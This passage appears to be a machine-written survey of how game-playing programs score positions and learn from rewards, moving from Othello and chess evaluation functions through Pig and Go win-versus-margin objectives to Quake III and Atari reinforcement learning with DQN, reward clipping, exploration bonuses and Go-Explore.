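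The 1980 tournament gave some evidence that a few extra moves of lookahead cannot make up for a poor evaluation function. The two worst programs searched deepest, looking an average of seven to eight moves ahead, while the better programs looked four or five moves ahead. This doesn't show that searching deeper made them worse, because Rosenbloom also reported that deeper searches improve play, and the programs differed in many other ways.

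A likely explanation is that a crude evaluation function is faster and so leaves time for a deeper search. Iago's evaluations took 3.95 milliseconds on average, and all but half a millisecond of that was spent counting legal moves. Without that count, each evaluation would have been about eight times faster. Each extra move of lookahead multiplied Iago's work by about four, so the time saved would have allowed one or two extra moves at most. It is unknown whether the two programs that searched deeply had simplified their evaluation functions to do so, because most of the programmers kept their methods secret.

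### Why chess programs can count pieces

Shannon put the piece values from the first section into a formula for a position *P*:

*f*(*P*) = 200Δ*K* + 9Δ*Q* + 5Δ*R* + 3(Δ*B* + Δ*N*) + Δ*P* − 0.5(Δ*D* + Δ*S* + Δ*I*) + 0.1Δ*M* + …

Each Δ is White's number minus Black's, so Δ*Q* is 1 when White has one more queen than Black. *K*, *Q*, *R*, *B*, *N* and *P* are the numbers of kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. *D*, *S* and *I* are the numbers of doubled, backward and isolated pawns, and *M* is the number of legal moves. At 0.1 per move, ten extra legal moves are worth as much as one pawn. Shannon called the 0.5 and the 0.1 rough estimates and gave the formula only as an illustration.

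Material, the total value of a player's pieces, dominates this formula, while Iago's had no term for the number of discs. The formulas differ because of how long each advantage lasts. Shannon wrote that an evaluation function should measure advantages that will probably last for more moves than the program can calculate. He left short-lived advantages, such as an attack on two pieces at once, to the search.

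A captured chess piece leaves the board for good, and a player can gain a new one only by promoting a pawn. If White is a rook ahead when the search stops, White will usually still be ahead several moves later. An extra rook also gives White more moves and more ways to attack, while an extra disc in Othello gives the opponent another disc to capture. By Shannon's test, the number of stable discs is Othello's closest equivalent to material in chess.

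Even a lasting lead may not be enough to win. *Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974) describes an endgame in which White is one pawn ahead and wins easily by walking the king round to attack Black's pawns. Adding one pawn to each side, on two particular squares that face each other, makes the game a draw, presumably because the new pawns block the king's route. White is one pawn ahead in both positions, so a program that only counts pieces would rate them the same.

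### Captures and the horizon effect

Even in chess, the piece count is unreliable in the middle of an exchange, as with the queens in the first section. Shannon suggested a second function, *g*(*P*), to detect unsettled positions. It equals 1 if a less valuable piece attacks a more valuable one, if a piece has more attackers than defenders, or if there is a check to deal with, and 0 otherwise. The program would follow each line of play until *g* reached 0, for at least two moves and at most about ten, and only then apply the formula.

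Later programs did this with a *quiescence search*. After the ordinary search reaches its limit, the program follows captures until no further capture would change the balance, then counts the pieces. This solves the problem of the queens, but it divides the search into an ordinary part that considers every move and a quiescence part that considers only captures or a few other forcing moves.

In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, Berliner (1973) coined the term *horizon effect* for the errors a program makes because it stops searching at a fixed point and evaluates the position there. In his best-known example, a pawn on b5 attacks a White bishop on a4. The bishop can retreat to b3, but Black then traps it by advancing another pawn from c5 to c4, so White will lose the bishop either way.

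Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, retold the example in modern notation. Suppose the program searches three moves ahead, counting each player's turn separately, and then follows only captures:

- If the bishop retreats at once, Black's pawn advance falls within the three moves. The quiescence search then finds the capture of the bishop, so the program counts it as lost.
- If White first pushes a pawn to e5, it attacks a Black knight. Should Black take the bishop, White can take the knight in return, so Black's best reply is to capture the pawn on e5. White then retreats the bishop to b3, and the three moves are over. Black's advance to c4 is not a capture, so the quiescence search leaves it out. The program concludes that it has saved the bishop at the cost of a pawn.

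The program therefore pushes the pawn and loses it. Its bishop is still in danger on the next turn, so it searches for another delay and finds that it can take a Black bishop with its rook, let the knight recapture, and then retreat its own bishop. By Shannon's values, giving up the pawn and trading a rook for a bishop loses 3 points, as much as losing the original bishop would have, and Black can still trap the program's bishop. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from a strong lead to a hopeless position.

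This is a planning failure. The piece count correctly makes losing a bishop worse than losing a pawn, but the search ends before the loss of the bishop appears. Fixing this may take much more lookahead than one would expect, because each sacrifice delays the loss by two more moves. Some programs of the time checked their best line of play by extending it two more moves. Berliner pointed out that this reveals threats that take one move to carry out, but not threats that take two. He preferred to use the same rules in the ordinary search and the quiescence search.

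The horizon effect can also make a program take an advantage too early. In another of Berliner's positions, White has a pawn close to promotion. The program advances it at once, because this wins Black's last knight for the pawn within three moves. If White first spent two moves repositioning a bishop, Black could not stop the pawn, even by giving up the knight, and White would get a queen. The program misses this because the promotion is beyond its search depth.

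Faster computers have removed most of these simple cases. Friedel described a position in which many programs of the early 1980s threw away a win by giving up pawns to save a doomed rook. In 2020 he tried to recreate the mistake for readers by limiting a browser-based chess program to a thousandth of a second per move, but the program still won easily.

### Evaluation functions learned from results

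All the weights so far came from people's judgement. Shannon had suggested that a second program could make small changes to the weights and keep the values that won the most games, though he doubted that any method then known was practical. Rosenbloom did something similar by hand. He started with his own opinions about the four components, played a few versions of Iago against each other and kept the best.

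In *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning*, Buro (2000) chose which parts of the board the Othello program Logistello should examine, such as whole rows, diagonals, edges and blocks in the corners. The program then learned the value of every arrangement of discs in each part.

Each of the nine squares in a corner block can be empty, black or white, so the block has 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements, and Logistello has a table with a weight for each. The value of a disc on an x-square can therefore depend on whether the corner is occupied; Norvig had to write a special rule for this. The patterns for lines across the board cover mobility, because whether a move is legal depends on the discs along a line.

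To evaluate a position, Logistello looks up 46 such arrangements and adds their weights. It also adds a weight for whether the number of empty squares is odd or even, which helps predict who will move last. It has separate weights for 13 stages of the game, about 1.2 million in all.

Logistello fitted these weights to several million positions from games that it had played against itself. Each position had a label *r*, which was either its true value under perfect play or an approximation. If *e*(*p*) is the evaluation of position *p*, the fitting process looks for the weights that make

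Σ (*r* − *e*(*p*))²

as small as possible. If a position's label is 10 and the weights give 4, for example, that position adds 36 to the total. An arrangement gets a high weight if it tends to occur in positions that turn out well, whether or not it contains many discs.

Buro compared this with an earlier version of Logistello that used a simpler statistical method to set its weights. The improvement was about as large as the gain from looking two moves further ahead or using a computer about ten times as fast. In August 1997 Logistello, running on an ordinary PC, won all six games against Takeshi Murakami, the human world champion.

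AlphaZero, which DeepMind published in 2018, plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without needing people to choose the patterns. It began with the rules and trained a neural network on games against itself. Part of the network's output is a value between −1 and 1 for the position. Training reduces the squared difference between this value and the result of the game, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Nobody gave the network Shannon's piece values, so if an extra queen raises the value, that is because players with an extra queen tended to win the training games.

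A learned value is still a forecast, and it can be inaccurate in positions unlike those in the training games. Takizawa may have found an example of this in Edax, one of the strongest Othello programs. Some positions took a very long time to solve even though Edax's evaluation function predicted a large win for one side. He suggested that the function might make large, systematic errors in positions that rarely occur in real games.

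These errors could slow his proof down but could not make it wrong, because he used the evaluation function only to decide what to search. He began with the nearly three million different positions that can occur after ten moves and had Edax estimate the result of each. He then chose 2,587 whose predicted results, if all correct, would mean that perfect play from the start leads to a draw. To check the predictions, he searched positions with 36 empty squares that could follow from the chosen ones. When a result differed from the estimate, his program worked out which further positions it needed to solve. All 2,587 predictions held, which proved that Othello is a draw if neither player makes a mistake, as expert players had expected.

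Takizawa also wrote a program that never loses. It looks up its moves in his results until 36 squares are empty and then has Edax search to the end of the game. But if the opponent makes a mistake, the program may settle for a draw in a position it could have won. Takizawa left the problem of always finding the best move for later work.

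## Pig and Go: more points or more wins

An Othello program that can search to the end of the game can safely maximise its margin, but when the result is uncertain, doing so can lead it to win fewer games. Suppose one move wins by 1 point for certain, while another wins by 40 half the time and loses by 2 the other half. The second move has a higher average margin, 19 points against 1, but it loses half its games. In the dice game Pig, we can calculate exactly how much it matters whether a player maximises points or wins.

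### Hold at 20

In Pig, two players race to 100 points. On each turn, a player rolls a die repeatedly until they roll a 1 or choose to stop, which is called *holding*. A player who holds adds the sum of the turn's rolls to their score, while a player who rolls a 1 scores nothing for the turn.

Suppose a player has *k* points so far this turn. Rolling again either adds 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 points or loses all *k*, so on average it changes the turn total by

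(2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 − *k*)/6 = (20 − *k*)/6.

A player with 14 points in the current turn gains 1 point on average by rolling again, and a player with 26 loses 1. At 20 the average change is 0. A player therefore earns the most points per turn, on average, by rolling until the turn total reaches at least 20 and then holding. A player who does this banks nothing in about 62% of turns and between 20 and 25 points in the rest, for an average of about 8.1.

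Suppose the opponent has 99 points, and the player has banked 75 and made 20 this turn. If the player holds, the opponent wins with any roll except a 1, so the player gets another turn only one time in six. The player would then need 5 points and win about 78% of the time, counting the games in which both players roll a 1 and try again. Holding therefore wins about 13% of games.

If the player rolls, a 5 or a 6 wins at once. After a 3 or a 4 they need at most 2 more points, so any roll but a 1 wins, which has a probability of 0.833. After a 2 they need 3 more points, and the probability of getting them is 0.806. The chance of making 5 points this turn is

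(0.806 + 0.833 + 0.833 + 1 + 1)/6 ≈ 0.745.

Rolling wins at least 74% of games, and slightly more in practice because the opponent may also roll a 1.

By average points, the two choices are equal here. If the player had banked 74 and made 21 this turn, the average would favour holding by a sixth of a point, although rolling would win more than five times as often. The failure comes from the objective of maximising average points. Once the turn total reaches 20, every further roll is at best an even bet on points, so a program that looked ahead through all the possible rolls of the turn would still hold.

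### Solving Pig

A program that plays for wins needs to know the chance of winning from every situation. Let *P*(*i*, *j*, *k*) be that chance for a player who has banked *i* points and made *k* this turn, against an opponent with *j*. If *i* + *k* is at least 100, the player can hold and win, so *P* is 1. Otherwise *P* is the larger of these two numbers:

- hold: 1 − *P*(*j*, *i* + *k*, 0)
- roll: [1 − *P*(*j*, *i*, 0) + *P*(*i*, *j*, *k* + 2) + *P*(*i*, *j*, *k* + 3) + … + *P*(*i*, *j*, *k* + 6)]/6

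The subtractions from 1 are there because the turn passes to the opponent, whose chance of winning is the player's chance of losing.

A program can't simply work backwards from the end of the game, because two players who both roll a 1 are back where they started. When both have 99 points, for example, the player to move wins with probability *W* = 5/6 + (1 − *W*)/6, which has *W* on both sides. Solving for *W* gives 6/7, or about 0.857, but the whole game has about half a million situations whose winning probabilities depend on one another.

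*Playing Pig Optimally* (2020) describes how the computer scientist Todd Neller solved them with *value iteration*. His program starts with a guess for every situation and applies the formulas repeatedly until the numbers stop changing. When both players have 99 points, a guess of 0 becomes 1, then 0.833, 0.861 and 0.856, and soon settles at 0.857.

Plots by Neller's colleague Clif Presser show that hold-at-20 is close to optimal only while both scores are low. When either player has a high score, the best policy is to try to win on the current turn. Between these extremes, the best stopping point varies irregularly with both scores, though players should generally take more risks when behind and hold sooner when ahead.

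Hold-at-20 still does fairly well. The optimal player beats it in 58.7% of games when going first and 52.2% when going second, or about 55% if the players take turns going first. *Practical Play of the Dice Game Pig* (Neller and Presser, 2010) describes a close-to-optimal rule that people could use at the table, which requires remembering only three numbers and doing some mental arithmetic.

In a two-dice version of Pig, a single 1 loses the turn total, *k*, and a double 1 also loses the banked points, *i*. Of the 36 possible rolls, 25 contain no 1 and add 8 points on average, 11 lose the turn total, and one of those 11 also loses the banked points. Another roll therefore changes the player's total by (200 − 11*k* − *i*)/36 on average. A player maximising this average would hold at a turn total of 19 with nothing banked, and at 14 with 50 banked.

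*Deriving the Optimal Strategy for the Two Dice Pig Game* (2022) tested fixed stopping points from 10 to 35 against optimal play. The best was 23, which won 47.5% of games and is higher than any stopping point given by the average-points rule. In a race to 100, it is presumably worth risking some banked points to get there sooner.

### Average score or win rate in Go

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19×19, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Black moves first, so White receives extra points called *komi*, often 7.5. The game has no dice, so a program that could search to the end could treat it like Othello. Real programs can't search that far, so they rely on estimates to choose moves. As in Pig, the move with the best average score may not be the most likely to win.

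Chen (2004) wrote that the evaluation functions in Go programs almost always estimated territory, and that the programs tried to maximise it. He thought this would make sense if the players were gambling for a dollar a point. In a tournament, where a win by one point is as good as a win by a hundred, he argued that programs should maximise their probability of winning.

*Monte Carlo* programs evaluate a move by averaging the results of many random games that begin with it. The programmer can either average the final scores or count each game as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. According to Bouzy and Helmstetter's *Monte-Carlo Go Developments*, the first such program, which Bernd Brügmann wrote in 1993, averaged the scores.

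An early version of the program Crazy Stone also used the score. Coulom reports in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that it won a 9×9 tournament against eight other programs, though he thought luck was probably one of the main factors over only six rounds. In 100-game matches, it beat Indigo, another Monte Carlo program, 61% of the time. It won only 25% of its games against GNU Go, and 36% when it had four times as much time.

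By 2007, Crazy Stone was choosing the move with the best winning rate. Coulom (2007), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone*, described the resulting style as "Win by 0.5, Lose by a lot". This version beat the program KCC Igo 15 to 4 on the full-sized board. But Crazy Stone had also learned patterns from human games and found a better way to divide its simulations among the moves, and Coulom does not say how much the switch to winning rate contributed.

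Chaslot, Saito and colleagues (2006) found the opposite. In a footnote to *Monte Carlo Strategies for Computer Go*, they reported that their program was stronger when it averaged scores, although other programmers used the percentage of wins. They gave no figures and thought many factors affected the choice.

One possible factor is that the score gives more information per random game. If two moves each win 98 random games out of 100, their win rates are tied, but their average scores may still differ. This could have mattered because the program could play at most 20,000 random games per evaluation under tournament conditions.

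The win rate still became the usual choice. Gelly and Silver (2011) describe the value that Monte Carlo search gives each position as simply a prediction of who will win.

### Why strong programs give points away

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program from 2016, and its successors learned from a reward that depended only on who won. People who studied their games noticed that the programs often gave up points near the end for no apparent reason.

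Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, explain this with a curve for the chance of winning. If a player expects to finish *L* points ahead, komi included, and then receives *x* bonus points, the chance of winning is approximately

1/(1 + exp(−β(*L* + *x*))),

where β is higher when the final score is more certain. The curve is steep when the game is close and almost flat when one player is far ahead.

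With β = 1 and no bonus points, a player who expects to win by 10 has a 99.995% chance of winning, and a mistake that loses 3 points lowers it only to 99.91%. In a game with an expected lead of half a point, the same mistake lowers the chance from 62% to 8%. A program probably can't estimate its chances accurately enough to detect a change of less than a tenth of a percentage point, so when it is far ahead it picks almost at random between good moves and slightly wasteful ones.

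A program also gives up some points to make a win safer. A player who is 10 points ahead may do well to give up 5 of them to remove the opponent's last chance of a comeback. A program that is behind may instead try moves that fail badly unless the opponent makes a mistake, because losing by 50 is no worse than losing by 1.

This doesn't matter if the program only has to win, but it is a problem for people who want to learn the best endgame moves from it. Morandin and colleagues also wanted a program that could play well with a handicap, but a program that starts a game almost certain to lose has the same difficulty telling good moves from bad ones.

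### Training on the score

The obvious remedy is to reward the margin instead of the win. Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Leela Zero Score*, after finding no published evidence for the common claim among Go programmers that it did not work. They trained Leela Zero, an open-source copy of one of AlphaGo's successors, to predict the final difference in points on the 9×9 board, a number from −81 to 81. In each round it played 2,000 games against itself and trained on them. The new version replaced the old one only if it won at least 55% of 400 games between them, so the researchers still selected for wins even though the network learned from scores.

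After 1.4 million games, the program played sensible Go but had stopped improving. Pasqualini and colleagues compared it with SAI, a program by many of the same researchers that learned from wins and losses. The score-trained program was rated about 1,500 Elo points lower, which means it would win about one game in 5,600 against SAI. The comparison rests on one training run of the score-trained program, and SAI had also trained with many different values of komi, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

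The program's style suggests that the reward explains some of it. Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, beat it 14 games to 1, although it had a clear advantage in several of the games it lost. It seemed to avoid sacrificing a few stones for a better result later. In balanced positions, it repeatedly lost by attacking to increase its margin when it could have settled for a narrow win. A Pig player who holds at 20 against an opponent with 99 makes a similar mistake, but by taking too little risk rather than too much.

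### Adding the score back

SAI can play for points even though it is trained only on wins and losses. Its network estimates *L* and β for each position, but training compares only the resulting chance of winning with the actual result. To learn the whole curve, the network needs results from games with different numbers of bonus points. SAI therefore starts some training games from the middle of earlier ones, with komi adjusted so that the position is about even. For example, if Black is 12 points ahead, White receives 12 more bonus points.

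During play, a setting called λ controls how much weight SAI gives to the margin. In the simplest case, SAI calculates how many bonus points would move its chance of winning part of the way towards 50%, then chooses moves as if it had received them. With λ = 0 it gets no bonus and plays only to win. With λ = 1 it always plays as if the game were even, so it tries to gain every point it can.

In the earlier example, a player 10 points ahead with λ = 0.5 acts as if the chance of winning were 75%, which corresponds to a handicap of about 9 points. The 3-point mistake now lowers that chance from 75% to 13%, which gives SAI a strong incentive to avoid it. In an even game, the adjustment is zero whatever λ is. SAI therefore plays for a large margin only when it is already ahead, which avoids the worst fault of the score-trained program.

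The first version, in *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018), called λ the "common sense" parameter. Morandin and colleagues report that on the 9×9 board SAI beat a professional player, and also beat a player of professional strength after giving away 6 extra points. It played fewer wasteful moves than Leela Zero.

KataGo, another strong Go program, gives the score a direct but limited role. Pasqualini and colleagues describe its objective as a weighted sum of the win rate and the average of a nonlinear function of the score difference. The function matters because plain points have no upper limit, so a large enough margin could outweigh any risk of losing. Suppose instead that a program gets 1 for a win and a bonus for points that levels off at 0.1. It would never give up more than 10 percentage points of its chance of winning for a larger margin, but it would choose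 the larger margin when two moves win equally often.

### Quake III: learning what each point is worth

In a video game with many ways of scoring, a designer may not know how much each kind of point should count. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues let their programs learn this in the Capture the Flag mode of Quake III Arena, a 1999 shooting game (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018). Two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Players can tag opponents to send them back to base.

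A match has 4,500 steps, and the researchers used a discount factor of 0.99. A reward one minute (900 steps) away therefore counts for about a ten-thousandth of its value. A program rewarded only for winning learned nothing.

The game's own points arrive much sooner. A player gets 6 points for capturing the flag, 5 when a teammate captures it, 2 for tagging an opponent who is carrying it, and 1 for picking up a flag, returning one or tagging any other opponent. Nobody loses points when the other team captures a flag. A program trained on these points has less reason to defend than one trained to win, because it can earn plenty of points in a match it loses.

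Jaderberg and colleagues trained 30 programs at once, each with its own table of rewards for 13 events, including captures by the other team. The researchers decided only that events good for the program's team should start with positive rewards and bad ones with negative rewards, and drew the initial sizes at random. Training then worked at two levels:

- Each program learned to accumulate its own rewards by playing thousands of matches with and against the others.
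- At intervals, the system compared pairs of programs by their estimated chance of beating each other. If one was clearly weaker, it copied the other's policy and reward table. Some of the copied rewards then changed at random by 20% up or down.

A program that collected tags but lost its matches would therefore tend to lose its reward table too. Wins were needed only to identify which tables produced better players, not to guide each action.

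The learned rewards changed over the 450,000 training games. The reward for picking up the opponents' flag was large at first and later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting the other team capture a flag both doubled. The programs also spent more time defending their base towards the end of training. Rewarding flag pickups may help a beginner, who can't capture a flag without picking it up, but it matters less once a player does this routinely.

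The programs overtook strong human players after about 180,000 games, while a program trained on the game's standard points levelled off below them. The better programs had learned rewards, but they also trained in a population and had a memory that worked at two speeds. A test in which two copies of a program collected flags without opponents separates these effects better. Programs trained in a population on the standard points averaged 14 flags per match. Programs with learned rewards and otherwise the same design averaged 23, and adding the two-speed memory raised this to 37. The test measures navigation and teamwork rather than winning, but it suggests that the learned rewards helped.

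In a *Capture the Flag* tournament with 40 people, teams of two humans captured an average of 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two programs. The programs had faster reactions, so Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) also trained some with a delay of about a quarter of a second. Strong human players won only 21% of their games against these.

Selection for wins can only correct weaknesses that the other programs in the population exploit. Two professional games testers practised for six hours against a pair of the programs on one complex map. They studied the programs' preferred routes, drew maps and coordinated their captures to avoid those routes. By the end they were winning consistently. When the map changed every game, as it had in training, they won only 25% of the time.

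## Atari games: one score as the training signal

The Quake III programs had separate rewards for 13 kinds of event. Programs that play Atari games usually have a single reward, the change in the on-screen score. This convention comes from the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE).

### The same reward for dozens of games

For each game, ALE finds the score and detects when the game has ended, so a program can play a submarine game and a boxing game through the same interface. Bellemare and colleagues wanted to know how well one method could learn many different tasks, so they tuned their learners on five games and tested them with the same settings on 50 others. Commercial developers had made the games for people, so the researchers could not design the tasks to suit their methods.

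The score means something different in each game. In Pong, ALE reports the program's points minus its opponent's, and the first player to reach 21 wins, so a positive final score always means a win. Double Dunk, a basketball game, also reports the difference in points. The best learner lost by 13 points on average, but a policy that pressed nothing scored 0 because it never really started to play. In Tennis, a player who refuses to serve can't lose a point, and ALE has a time limit partly because such a game would never end.

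This resembles playfun's permanent pause in Tetris, but in Double Dunk a better option was available. A tree search using the same score won by 24 points, so not playing was a planning failure.

### How DQN learns from the score

DQN, or deep Q-network, is a learning program from DeepMind. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues first tested it on seven games in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), and DeepMind published results for 49 games in 2015. Because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving, DQN's neural network receives the last four frames the program has looked at, shrunk and converted to greyscale. For each joystick action, the network outputs a number *Q*(*s*, *a*), which estimates the total discounted reward the program will collect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and plays as well as possible afterwards.

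DQN usually takes the action with the highest *Q*, but it also makes some random moves to discover better ones. In the 2013 experiments, all its moves were random at first, and the share fell to one in ten over the first million frames.

Suppose an action earns a reward *r* and leads to a new situation *s*′. DQN then calculates a target

*y* = *r* + γ × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where the maximum is over all the actions *a*′ available next. The target is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Training adjusts the network to make (*y* − *Q*(*s*, *a*))² smaller.

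In Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Suppose the network estimates a move's value at 0.5, the ball then hits a brick for a reward of 1, and the best next move has an estimated value of 2. With γ at 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.98, so the network should raise its estimate for the first move. When the network next trains on a move that leads to this situation, the higher estimate will be part of that move's target, so the value of a reward gradually spreads to earlier moves. DQN also stores its recent experience and trains on random samples from it, so it can learn from the same hit many times.

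The 2015 version of DQN used a discount factor of 0.99 and chose 15 actions a second, as the Quake III programs did, so a reward ten seconds away kept about 22% of its value. This was enough for DQN to find a good long-term strategy in Breakout. It learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball would bounce around behind it and knock out bricks from the back, as Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) describe in *From Pixels to Actions*.

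In River Raid, shooting a fuel container earns points at once, while collecting it lets the player fly for longer. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) reports that general learning programs do not treat the fuel as valuable and soon die. A longer flight earns more points, so the programs probably fail to collect fuel because they do not plan far enough ahead. But if the benefit comes more than a minute later, a discount factor of 0.99 nearly removes it from the objective, and planning further ahead would not help.

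DQN's training also used information that the score does not contain. It treated the loss of one life as the end of the game, so every death cut off future reward.

### Rewards of −1, 0 and 1

A point in Pong changes the score by 1, while an event in another game may be worth hundreds. This difference makes it hard to find training settings that work for every game. Mnih and colleagues therefore changed every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training, which is called *reward clipping*. They acknowledged that clipping could hurt performance because the program can't tell large rewards from small ones.

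Clipping makes no difference in Pong, but in many games it makes the program maximise the number of times it scores rather than its total points. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost is worth at least 100 points and a pellet 25, according to *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016). After clipping, each is worth 1, so the program gets more reward for eating two pellets than for eating one ghost.

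The effect is worse in Bowling, where Toromanoff and colleagues found that their program learned to avoid strikes and spares. Ten strikes in a row produce one large reward of 300, which clipping reduces to 1, so the program gets more reward by knocking the pins down a few at a time. The researchers introduced this flaw in the objective themselves, since the game's own score favours strikes.

Some training methods avoid clipping. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* introduced Pop-Art, which adjusts the scale of the targets during training, and found that it could replace clipping without lowering overall performance. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) instead compresses the value estimates, training its network on approximately √(*z* + 1) − 1 in place of a positive total *z*. A total of 1 becomes 0.41, 100 becomes 9.05 and 10,000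 becomes 99. The program reverses this calculation before it compares actions, so it still maximises the actual points.

### From Breakout to Montezuma's Revenge

DeepMind compared DQN with a professional games tester on a scale where random play is 0% and the tester is 100%:

100 × (program's score − random score) / (tester's score − random score).

DQN beat earlier learning programs in 43 of the 49 games and scored above 75% in more than half of them, but its results varied widely from game to game. According to *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021), which reproduces many of the scores, DQN averaged 401 points in Breakout against the tester's 32, or 1,327%. In Pong it reached 132%. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) lists 452% for Atlantis, 43% for Alien and 7% for Asteroids.

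These percentages can mislead when the tester did badly. In Double Dunk, the tester lost by 15.5 points on average, random play by 18.6 and DQN by 18.1, which gives DQN 16%. A program that scored 0 by not playing would get 600%.

In Montezuma's Revenge, DQN scored 0. The player explores an underground pyramid of 24 rooms on each of three levels, and the first reward is for picking up a key in the first room. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) breaks this down into five steps:

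1. climb down a ladder from the starting platform
2. get across by a rope
3. climb down a second ladder
4. jump over a rolling skull
5. climb a third ladder to the key.

The key is worth 100 points. The player must then go back and open one of two doors for another 300, according to *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

Lintunen and Machado count about 70 decisions to reach the key. If only one exact sequence worked, a random player choosing among 18 actions would find it once in 18⁷⁰ (about 10⁸⁸) tries. Many sequences work, because pausing on a ladder does no harm. But the player still has to get past every obstacle, so the probabilities multiply. If a random player had a one-in-ten chance at each of the five steps, it would reach the key once in 100,000 tries.

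*Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* reports that random play earns a reward about once every half a million steps, or about nine hours of play at 15 decisions a second. The random player that Bellemare and colleagues tested averaged 0.3 points per game. Since the key is worth 100 points, that average would mean finding it about once in 330 games.

DQN would therefore probably find the key very few times before it stopped playing mostly at random. Until it finds the key, all its rewards are 0, so it has nothing to learn from. Discounting is a smaller obstacle here, because a reward 70 decisions away still keeps about half its value. In Private Eye, a detective game, an important item takes about 600 decisions to reach, and a reward that far away keeps only about 0.2% of its value.

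The score in Montezuma's Revenge is a good guide for any player who can get the first points, because the keys and doors that earn points are also needed to advance. DQN failed there mostly at planning, but ordinary search did not fix the problem, as both search methods that Bellemare and colleagues tried also scored 0.

### Rewards for exploring

When a game rarely awards points, one solution is to add a second number to the score. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) gave a version of DQN a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. The bonus was roughly proportional to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of times the program has seen the screen, so the hundredth visit earns about a tenth as much as the first. Exact screens seldom repeat, so the method estimates *N* from how familiar a screen looks. After 50 million frames of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the program had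 visited 15 rooms with the bonus and two without it.

A program trained this way maximises points plus a bonus for novelty, and may pass up points to see something new. The bonus shrinks as places become familiar, so the score gradually becomes more important.

A poorly designed exploration reward can have the same fault as playfun's frame counter. Lintunen and Machado's program, Wayfarer, learns skills from a reward for changes in slowly varying features of the game, such as which part of a building the player is in. A countdown timer also changes slowly, so a program could collect this reward by watching the timer. Lintunen and Machado reduce the problem by training the network to work out which action the program took from the screens before and after it. This training favours features that the player can control.

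DeepMind's Agent57, from 2020, learns how much weight to give the second number, the novelty bonus. It trains a family of policies with different novelty weights and discount factors, and a controller chooses among them by the game score they earn. As in the Quake III experiment, the rewards used to train the policies differ from the measure used to select them.

Agent57 was the first program to beat the human reference score in all 57 games of the standard set, though in Skiing only narrowly. *Agent57* (2020) gives its Skiing score as −4,203, plus or minus 608, against a human reference of −4,336. The program also needed a huge amount of practice. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that in Alien, where the human reference is about 7,100, Agent57 averaged 3,094 after 1 billion frames and 252,890 after 90 billion, which is about 47 years of continuous play at 60 frames a second.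 The paper's own program, MEME, averaged 41,049 in Alien after 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play.

### Go-Explore's archive

Go-Explore finds distant rewards without adding a bonus to the score. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, argue that earlier programs often lost track of promising places, or failed to get back to them because they kept making random moves on the way. Go-Explore keeps an archive of places it has reached and repeats four steps:

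1. Choose a place from the archive, favouring the more promising ones.
2. Restore the emulator to the saved state there.
3. Take 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time so that the player keeps moving in one direction.
4. Add any new places to the archive. If the program has reached a known place with a higher score or by a shorter route, replace the old record.

The program can't store every screen, so it groups similar ones into *cells* by shrinking the picture and using fewer shades of grey. Two frames that show the player at almost the same spot on a ladder will usually fall into the same cell. Once the archive contains a cell halfway to the key, the next attempt can start there, so the program doesn't have to get past all the earlier obstacles by chance again.

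Go-Explore's first phase produces a list of button presses that works only if the game behaves exactly as before, so a second phase trains a policy from the best sequences. Training starts near the end of a sequence, where the next reward is close, and moves the starting point earlier as the policy improves. The researchers also used *sticky actions*, where the emulator randomly repeats the previous action a quarter of the time, so the policy can't succeed by memorising button presses.

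The resulting policies averaged 43,791 points in Montezuma's Revenge. The previous best under these conditions was 11,618, and the human reference was 4,753. In Pitfall!, a jungle game, the policies averaged 6,954 points, just above the human reference of 6,463. Earlier programs had scored no points in Pitfall! under the same conditions.

Ecoffet and colleagues then defined the cells by the player's room and position and, in Montezuma's Revenge, also by the level and the keys held. When choosing a cell to start from in that game, the program gave more weight to cells with more keys, and a tenth of the usual weight to cells one level behind the furthest level reached. The average score rose to 1,731,645 in Montezuma's Revenge, above the human world record of 1.2 million, and to 102,571 in Pitfall!, where the maximum is about 112,000.

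The keys, rooms and levels affected only where the program explored. It kept the highest-scoring routes and trained its final policy on points, so exploring did not come at the expense of scoring. The result depended heavily on knowledge people had supplied and on the ability to restore a saved game. A version that kept the knowledge about rooms and keys, but had to walk back to each place instead of restoring a saved game, averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 in Pitfall!.

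In Montezuma's Revenge, the score keeps rising after a player has explored everything. Ecoffet and colleagues considered the game solved at the end of the third level, but without a time limit, one policy often passed 40 million points in about 58 hours of play.

### Which humans?

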